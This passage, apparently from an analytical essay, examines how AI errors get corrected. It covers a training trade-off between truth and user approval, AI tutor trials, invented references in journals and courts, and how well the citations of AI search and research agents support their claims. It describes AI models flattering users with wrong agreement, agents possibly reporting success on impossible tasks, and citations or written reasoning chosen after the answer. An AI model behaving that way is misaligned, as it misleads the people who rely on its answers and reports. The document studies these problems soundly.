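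Even then, training can still favour correct replies. Suppose it scores each reply as *T* + *wS*, where *T* is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, *S* is how much the user likes the reply, and *w* is the weight the developer gives to being liked. A student wrongly insists that the limit is 6 g. If *S* is 0.9 for agreeing and 0.3 for correcting the student (the numbers are invented), the correction scores 1 + 0.3*w* and the agreement scores 0.9*w*. Training therefore favours the correction as long as *w* is below about 1.7.

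Now suppose the graders recognise the correct dose only one time in ten, and otherwise give both replies the same mark for truth. The correction's average advantage on *T* falls from 1 to 0.1, and *w* has to stay below about 0.17. The risk therefore depends heavily on how well the developer can measure truth. A user can show approval with a click, but checking a claim about a court ruling may take a lawyer an hour.

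Researchers could test Klein's argument by asking a model the same questions twice, once neutrally and once as a user who clearly favours a wrong answer. If the goals conflict as Klein says, the model will make more errors the second time. The difference should grow when developers give user approval more weight in training, and it should be smaller on sums and other tasks where a program can check the answer. The April 2025 ChatGPT update went in the predicted direction, but it is a weak test because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

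Similar comparisons would test the other goals. If speed competes with truth, a research agent given less time to search should make more unsupported claims, not just write shorter reports. If task completion competes with truth, agents given impossible tasks should sometimes report success, and do so more often when their training rewarded finishing.

The prediction would fail if a model made no more errors for the insistent user than for the neutral one, and users liked it as much as competing models. If developers could eliminate the difference in errors only by making models that users abandoned, the conflict would be real, and better training methods alone would not resolve it.

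## The view that people and institutions should do the correcting

Teachers and textbooks have always made mistakes, and some educators think an AI tutor should be judged as they are, by whether exams, classmates and instructors catch enough of its errors. On this view, if they do, schools don't need to wait for a model that can reliably show which of its claims are right. Schools, scientific journals and courts have dealt with AI errors for several years, and researchers have counted some of the errors they missed.

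### Accuracy multiplied by use

Rowe and Schuwirth, who supplied the paracetamol example, point out that a resource can't help students who don't open it, so they multiply its accuracy by the share of students who use it. A clinical reference that is 95% accurate and used by 20% of students scores 0.19. An AI tutor that is 88% accurate and used by 65% scores 0.57, three times as much. Rowe's notes compare this to vaccination, where a moderately good vaccine that most people take can prevent more illness than a better one that few take.

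Their full formula also subtracts what students would have achieved anyway:

Net learning benefit = *U* × [(1 − *E*) × *B* + *E* × *C* − baseline]

*U* is the share of students who use the tutor and *E* is its error rate. *B* is what a student gains from correct guidance, *C* is the effect of wrong guidance after any later correction, and the baseline is how students do without AI. The table applies the formula to two comparisons that Rowe and Schuwirth make. For simplicity, correct guidance is assumed to teach a point fully (*B* = 1) and wrong guidance to teach nothing (*C* = 0).

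| Resource | Accuracy × use | Net benefit, baseline 62% | Net benefit, baseline 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% accurate, 20% use it | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 88% accurate, 65% use it | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 99% accurate, 10% use it | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 90% accurate, 70% use it | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The 62% baseline comes from their pharmacology example, and at that level the popular tutors still do much better. If students already get 85% right, the first two resources do equally well, because a tutor that is right 88% of the time can improve on that only slightly.

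Wrong answers can also do harm, so *C* can be negative. With the 62% baseline, the 88% tutor loses its lead over the 95% reference once a wrong answer sets a student back about one and a half times as much as a right one helps. A wrong drug dose could easily do that. Rowe and Schuwirth accept this and want tutors to be more than 95% accurate on doses and contraindications, but would allow 85–90% for explaining concepts.

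The formula treats accuracy and use as independent. Rowe calls this its biggest theoretical weakness in the notes, since students who notice mistakes may stop using the tutor.

### How much correction the argument needs

An earlier version of Rowe's essay works through the example of a mathematics tutor that is right 87% of the time and that 70% of students use regularly. Without it, students master 65% of the material.

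1. Correct guidance adds 87% × 70% × 15%, or 9.1 percentage points. The 15% is the assumed improvement in mastery from extra practice.
2. Errors subtract 13% × 70% × 20%, or 1.8 points, because 20% of the errors persist.
3. Multiplying the difference by 1.15 for greater engagement gives 8.4 points, so mastery rises to 73.4%.

The engagement effect seems to be counted twice, first as the 15% and then as the 1.15. Without the last step, the gain is 7.3 points. Few of the inputs have citations, so they are best read as assumptions.

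The 20% figure matters most for error correction. Rowe derives it in stages: about half of the misconceptions from wrong instruction survive the first week, practice and homework reduce that to about 30%, and discussion and assessment reduce it to 15–20% by the end of a unit. The tutor's benefit would fall from 8.4 points to 5.3 if half the errors persisted instead of a fifth, and it would disappear if none were corrected.

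In the later version, Rowe and Schuwirth warn that errors may not fade like this when they come from a source that students can't easily question or trace. They also cite psychological research showing that unlearning a mistake takes more effort than learning the right answer first.

Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology has tested part of this view. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a statistics chatbot and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 learners had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those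 who didn't.

If the other 85% of errors persisted in Rowe's mathematics example, the gain would shrink from 8.4 points to 1.6. Rowe's argument therefore relies heavily on later corrections. The lower figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because an exam may expose a mistake that a student missed in September. The experiment doesn't show whether the same learners would have caught the same errors in a textbook. In the notes, Rowe proposes that comparison as the single most important follow-up study.

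Rowe and Schuwirth cite a more hopeful experiment, in which researchers seeded a tutor with misconceptions and its users ended the term no worse off than other students. The study they cite has the same title as *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), but that paper's abstract describes a different test. Researchers told students that an AI "peer" might get up to 40% of physics questions wrong. Students who talked through their misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher than a control group. Because the control group discussed the history of physics instead, the result shows that practice with an unreliable partner beats no practice, but not how many of the partner's mistakes the students caught.

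### What happened in classrooms

Randomised trials published in 2026 test whether tutors built on imperfect models help students overall. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in randomly chosen mathematics classes built half their lessons around a mode of Google's Gemini that uses leading questions. A teacher would set the goal, have pairs of students work with Gemini, and then lead a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Attendance records showed that 69% of students got the full 12 hours Google had asked for. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more, which counts against Rowe and Schuwirth's hope that tutors might narrow achievement gaps.

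Liu, Sweet and colleagues got the opposite result at the University of Maryland. Their paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Randomly chosen instructors gave their students optional access to an assistant that drew on their course materials. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second estimate had weaker statistical support. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

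The education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) doubts that the tutor caused this. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, he cites the paper's finding that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole 0.29 SD loss came from those users, they would have lost nearly 2 SD on average, which is hard to believe. Access may have changed how instructors or other students behaved, or the two sets of classes may have differed by chance. The trial is stronger evidence that students ignore an optional tutor than that using one lowers their grades.

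Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, also found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools made little use of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy built into its practice exercises. Nearly every student tried it, but they messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were small and were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI.

By contrast, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build tools for their own classes. Some made tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others had students interview simulated clients. Students scored higher on exams they took without AI.

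| Trial | How students met the tutor | Effect on achievement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools | Teachers ran lessons around it | +0.26 SD |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed their own tools | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Students could message it during daily practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
| University of Maryland | Students could open it if they wished | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

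In the two clear successes, a teacher decided what the AI was for. That fits the view, but the trials also differed in country, subject and software, and none randomised how closely teachers were involved. A university field experiment by Gallegos, an economist, came closer to testing it. Guidance on using a course assistant for learning raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. As evidence against the view, *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutors that planned their own lessons matched human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test.

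These trials support Rowe's claim that use matters. They provide much less evidence about correction, because they measured scores and not what happened to the tutors' mistakes. A class's average score can rise even if some students leave with a wrong formula. The main text of the Sierra Leone report gives no error rate for Gemini.

### Invented references in science

Science has editors, reviewers and searchable catalogues of nearly everything it publishes, so it ought to be good at catching false references. In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). The audit worked as follows:

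1. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large academic catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A small language model picked out entries that probably didn't refer to academic works. Excluding them left 2.33% unmatched.
3. A second attempt at extracting the titles, followed by another search, cut this to 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Scholar had a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

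Some references had always failed such a search because of bad formatting or gaps in the catalogues. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. Their method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science, law and the humanities. Extending the trend to December gave 146,932 invented references for 2025. A projection can't be that exact, and the figure is probably too low, because the test misses real titles with the wrong authors and invented titles that several papers have already copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

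Zhao and colleagues found that many papers contained one or two invented references among real ones, which is harder to deal with than a few careless authors with wholly fabricated bibliographies. Invented references were most common in social science and computer science, and more common in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI. Small teams and less experienced researchers were more likely to be responsible. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. The invented references tended to credit scientists who were already prominent.

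Moderation and peer review caught few invented references. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the preprints' invented references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals did better than the rest, but a journal's influence made no clear difference across the broad middle.

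In terms of the earlier formula, the journals repaired about 15% of these errors, close to the 14% in the hypothetical starting case. Anyone with a search engine could have found these errors, though nobody had asked the moderators to audit reference lists. An invented reference doesn't make the sentence it supports false, so the audit doesn't measure how many false findings got through. It does show that few people involved in publishing these papers had looked up every reference.

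### Invented cases in court

Courts have two advantages over journals. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes, and judges can punish them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI made up, usually fake citations. Counts from different dates in four sources indicate how the database has grown: Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill (2026).

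| Date | Cases listed | Average added per month since the previous count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 83 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 161 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 152 |

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the October cases. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. It contained 76 cases on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

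Some of the penalties are serious. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian lawyer had to pay that amount to the Law Society of Ontario, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360 reported in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A UK tribunal has referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator. Courts have also begun to add a duty to check citations to their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one US state's rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

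It is hard to tell whether any of this has worked. The database grew about twice as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and then levelled off. Sanctions may have helped. But a case enters the database only if someone notices the fake citation, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed fake citations, or how many lawyers use AI without trouble. If many more lawyers were using it by October, a steady number of cases would mean each was making fewer mistakes. Publicity alone clearly wasn't enough. When an early case made the news, Willison hoped it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and later called that hope naive.

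Professional penalties also miss many of the people responsible. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reports that most of the year's AI errors in UK courts came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. They have no licence to lose, and may have nobody to check their work. But the same report also describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a case that didn't exist, apparently after reading an AI answer in an internet search.

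### What publishers ask for, and what a machine can check

Journals began with rules about disclosure and responsibility. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advised journals to require authors to declare any use of AI, and said that people remain responsible for what they submit, including citations. Such rules establish who is responsible for an invented reference, but they don't make anyone check whether references exist. The share of invented references in PubMed Central kept rising through August 2025. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He and Bu in which, according to its title, journals' AI policies "fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing". Authors can use AI heavily and still cite accurately, so the study doesn't directly address invented references, but it suggests that many authors pay little attention to the policies.

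Conferences have had the same trouble. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, announced that it had found 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The company's commercial interest makes this finding weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it does show that such references passed expert review and that software could find them afterwards.

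Publishers could run that software before acceptance instead. Judging by the audit, an editor would have about two references to query for every three papers, because the audited papers averaged about 44 references each and the automated catalogue searches left 1.54% unmatched. Most queries would concern real works that are obscure or badly formatted, which is a good reason not to reject papers automatically. But an author who has read a real source can usually send a link or copy within minutes.

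Web links can be checked in a similar way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish links that no longer work from links that never existed. Charlotin has built PelAIkan, a reference checker for lawyers. With tools like these, institutions could catch most invented references at little cost. The poor record of the past few years is mainly due to how rarely anyone has checked.

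A real reference that doesn't support its claim is much harder to catch, because someone has to read the source and compare it with the sentence. Zhao and colleagues call this the more common problem. Charlotin's database lists fabricated and misrepresented authorities separately, and its entry for one British immigration case lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 people. One of his filings attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of this, he sent the court a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. A program that checked only whether the cases existed would have passed both versions.

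## Whether citations show where a claim came from

Chatbots, like that lawyer's filing, often cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim. Early AI search tools often gave links that didn't work. Links from the leading models now nearly always open, usually on a relevant page. Yet in the broadest recent test of AI research reports, the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Researchers have also begun to test whether models use the pages they cite or pick them after writing the claim.

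### How a system attaches a source

Most chatbots with web search cite as they write. The system numbers the pages it retrieves, and the model adds a number after a sentence, but that number may not match the page the sentence came from. The system may not even have visited the cited page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* warns that commercial systems can produce a web address from the model's weights instead of from browsing.

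A system can also write the answer first and find sources for it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search for a source plays no part in producing the answer. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved pages to answer from.) The citations may still support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a comparison in which human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% for citing while writing and 37% for citing afterwards.

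Anthropic offers developers a stricter method for documents they supply. As Anthropic's *Citations* explains, the system splits each document into sentences, and the model marks its claims with pointers to those sentences. Software then turns each pointer into the quoted passage and its location, such as a page number in a PDF. Since the quotation comes from the document itself, the model can't misquote it. But the model can point to the wrong passage or omit the pointer. Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation.

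The pointers show a reader exactly where to look, which is enough for checking a claim against a contract or a drug reference. They can't establish that Claude used these passages to write its answer, although Anthropic (2025), when it launched the feature, described them as the ones Claude "uses to generate responses".

All these methods cite documents that the system found or received after the user asked the question. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, instead looks for the answer's wording in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds:

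1. The developers build an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary.
2. From each point in the reply, the tool looks up the longest stretch that appears word for word in the data.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about 23 for a typical reply of 450 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each.
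4. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and the reply.

A user might see the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" highlighted and can open web pages from the training data that contain them. The tool's developers warn against treating such a page as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The method also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code in which every renamed variable broke the match. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the true source often no longer ranked first.

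### Four tests of one citation

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from an encyclopedia article about him. There are four separate things to test about that answer and its citation.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The link opens | The reader reaches the article | The address is dead or the model made it up |
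| The page is on topic | The page is about Ledger, the Joker or the film | The page is about a different actor's stage career |
| The page supports the claim | The article states that Ledger played the part | The page summarises a Batman cartoon and never mentions Ledger |
| The model used the page | The model took the name from the article | The model knew the name from training and attached the article afterwards |

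The passages the model received included the cartoon summary. The link in a citation to it would open, and the citation would count as on topic because the Joker appears in the summary, but the summary gives readers no reason to believe the claim.

Software can check the link, and a careful reader can check whether the page is on topic and supports the claim. But reading cannot show whether the model used the page, because the article looks the same either way. To find out, a researcher has to change what the model receives and see whether the answer or the citation changes. Wallat and colleagues also require a faithful citation to support the statement, so by their definition a model that misreports a page has cited it unfaithfully, even if the page shaped its answer.

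A citation can pass all four tests and still mislead, because the cited page may be wrong. The page may also have been written by another language model. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated.

### News answers in 2025

In early 2025, many citations failed the simplest of these tests. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with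 error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. According to TechStory, 154 of 200 Grok 3 citations led to broken links. Paid chatbots gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations.

Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested answers to ordinary news questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, they did not know which assistant had written each answer. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. About 45% had at least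 one significant problem of any kind. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, 76%, largely because of its sourcing.

The BBC had found significant problems in more than half of answers in its own round eight months earlier, so the assistants may have improved a little. But the second round covered many more countries and languages, so the comparison is rough. There seems to have been no third round. When the EBU called for AI rules in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

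For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Repeating the questions matters because a single test can't show whether a chatbot that cites a good page today will cite it again tomorrow.

### Support in research reports

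By 2026, the leading models had largely fixed their links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, with 130 questions from two existing collections. The test worked as follows:

1. An agent with web search wrote a report with citations.
2. A fixed program, with no language model involved, split the report into sentences and paired them with their citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also paired it with every uncited sentence before it.
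3. The system tried to download each cited page.
4. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and, separately, whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The claim failed if the page contradicted it, left it out or left it uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, calibrated the judge for the support test by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They don't report how often the judge and the human reviewers agreed.

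| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of questions.

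Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. A reader who accepted every citation that linked to a relevant page would have accepted almost as many bad citations as good ones.

A claim that fails the support test may still be true. The agent may have found it on another page, or known it already, and cited the wrong source. This is still a serious fault for error correction, because a reader who checks the citation won't find the evidence and can't tell whether the claim was miscited or made up.

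The scores may be too low. For the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters (about 800 words) of each page. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the support test had the same limit, but if it did, evidence further down a long page would have counted as missing. Pairing a citation with all the uncited sentences before it could also lower the scores, since the writer may have meant the citation to cover only the last one.

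The sample also seems smaller than 130 questions per model. One model succeeded on 83.3% of its questions, which is impossible with 130, because 108 successes would give 83.1% and 109 would give 83.8%. All the published success rates fit 30 questions per model. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 94% on topic and 48% supported is too wide to be due to chance.

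It is hard to say how much citation support has improved. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an earlier audit of AI search engines in which 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported by their sources. The 2026 scores fall on both sides of that figure, but research reports probably make claims that are harder to support than those in short search answers.

### Searching more

More searching might help, since it gives the agent more evidence to choose from. Onweller and colleagues tested this by giving two models different limits on tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a search or opens a page.

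| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92% of links still opened and more than 92% of pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models get worse at matching each fact to the page it came from as the number of pages grows.

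Another possible explanation is that an agent limited to two calls writes a short report with a few safe claims, while one with 150 attempts many specific ones. The percentages also don't show how many supported claims each report contains. Suppose one agent supports 8 of its 10 claims and another supports 58 of 100. The second scores 58% instead of 80%, but its report has about seven times as many supported claims, along with 42 unsupported ones for the reader to find instead of 2. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of claims at each call limit, and some may be small. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6%, for example, could come from 11 supported claims out of 14.

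The experiment covers only two models, and both companies have since released newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The result is still a good reason not to treat a long search as a sign of a well-sourced report.

### Where the errors start

A deep research agent usually has several components, each running a language model. "Searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" turn the results into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, since a claim or its citation can change each time one component passes it to another. The paper examines three leading open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research tasks.

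Their method compares each component's output with the material that component received, which is easier than comparing the final report with hundreds of web pages. It distinguishes four kinds of error, illustrated below with invented examples.

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The notes give a daily limit of 4 g, and the report gives 6 g |
| Relying on uncited input | The report repeats a warning about liver disease from a note that gave no source |
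| Uncited output | The note cites a drug reference for 4 g, and the report drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The report combines the dose and the liver warning, but cites only the source for the dose |

The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator represented and cited its material properly, the method checks the component that supplied the material, and so on until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

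The method attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although only 31% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences had an error, compared with 71% of the researchers' sentences. One reason for the mismatch is that much of what researchers write never reaches the report. Another is that the method checks the orchestrator before the researchers. If a researcher garbles a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. A perfect orchestrator therefore wouldn't necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors.

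About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and some of its reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. These errors should be repairable, because the system had evidence for the claim but failed to pass on the reference. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a worse problem, because hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its reports. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

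Components that condensed one document at a time did best. In AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single pages had an error, compared with 62% of the sentences in summaries that combined several pages. This fits the finding that support fell as searches got longer, since a model that searches more has more pages to combine.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts in place of the researchers' notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 65% to 70%, without reducing the overall quality of the reports. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain. With either repair, about 30% of the claims that needed a citation still lacked proper support.

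The method relies on a language model as judge, but Hirsch and colleagues checked it more thoroughly than most researchers do. Two people independently classified each of 50 sentences, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's verdict matched the human one 76% of the time.

### Answering without opening the page

The most recent of these tests shows that a model can cite an outdated page even when the right one is available. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as an athlete's club or the wording of a drug label. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an out-of-date article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores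 had replaced him five months earlier.

When Luna used OpenAI's own search, it answered 54% of the time without opening a page, relying on the short extracts in the search results. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same fixed search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. On sports questions, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

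These figures alone don't prove that opening a page helps, since models may skip it on questions that are harder for other reasons. Walters and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, but none when they put the same page directly into its input. A much smaller model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49.

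Walters and colleagues examined that smaller model's intermediate calculations to see why. They gave it a false statement about a footballer's club, together with his current Wikipedia page, and used two techniques to convert those calculations into scores for possible answers. When the model got the club wrong, the new club scored higher for part of the calculation, but the old one overtook it near the end. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer, so whether a model "used" a page can be a matter of degree.

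Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is much narrower than failing to support it. Contradictions affected between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers with the fixed search results, and 2.6% for Luna with its own search. These low rates are compatible with the poor support in research reports, because a question about who runs a company has a short answer that often appears in the first line of a page. The test may also overstate the models' performance, because most prompts required a fixed final line such as "cannot verify", which reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

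The same experiment provides the best evidence that citations can help people catch errors. When models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for a source, 27 of their 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. For up-to-date answers, only 6 of 694 did. In the earlier formula, that would put *s*, the share of errors that come with a signal, at roughly 0.8 for this kind of mistake, with very few false alarms. But readers see the signal only if they open the cited page. Even that may not be enough, since the link in the PayPal answer led to an old article on the company's own site.

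### Whether the model used the page

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that a cited page influenced the answer. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is not a reliable check, because it too may not have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues treat both citations and written reasoning as explanations that a model gives of itself. They cite research showing that models rely heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks, and for others produce it after settling on an answer. Khan and Bhuyan cite VERITAS, a 2025 project in which Zhichao Xu and colleagues examined two search agents and found that the agents' reasoning did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers.

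In the only direct comparison Walters and colleagues made, citations were no more accurate when the model wrote out its reasoning. The cited pages contradicted 6.4% of gemma-4-31b's answers with reasoning on and 4.9% with it off.

Wallat and colleagues therefore tested citations by taking a phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, adding it to a document that didn't otherwise support the claim, and asking the question again. If the model had chosen its citations by understanding the documents, the added phrase shouldn't have mattered. But it cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when it had already cited it for something else, and in 12% when the document was random.

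Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control that ran the same question without the planted words. In the Joker example, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the cartoon summary. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there. This happened with 9% to 15% of cited sentences in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% in a set based on other web pages.

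The control also shows a problem with this kind of test. If the model already cites a document for one sentence, it will usually cite that document again, whether or not anyone tampers with it. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may partly reflect this. Their 57% doesn't have that problem, but it comes from a different model and scoring method, so neither study gives a rate that applies to chatbots in general.

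Khan and Bhuyan admit that a citation may move for an innocent reason, since the altered passage does contain the planted words and the model was told to answer from the passages. That explanation seems weak in the Joker case, because the added fragment contains nothing about which part Ledger played. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. If a model answered from memory and then chose a page to cite by its meaning, the planted words would not move the citation and the model would pass.

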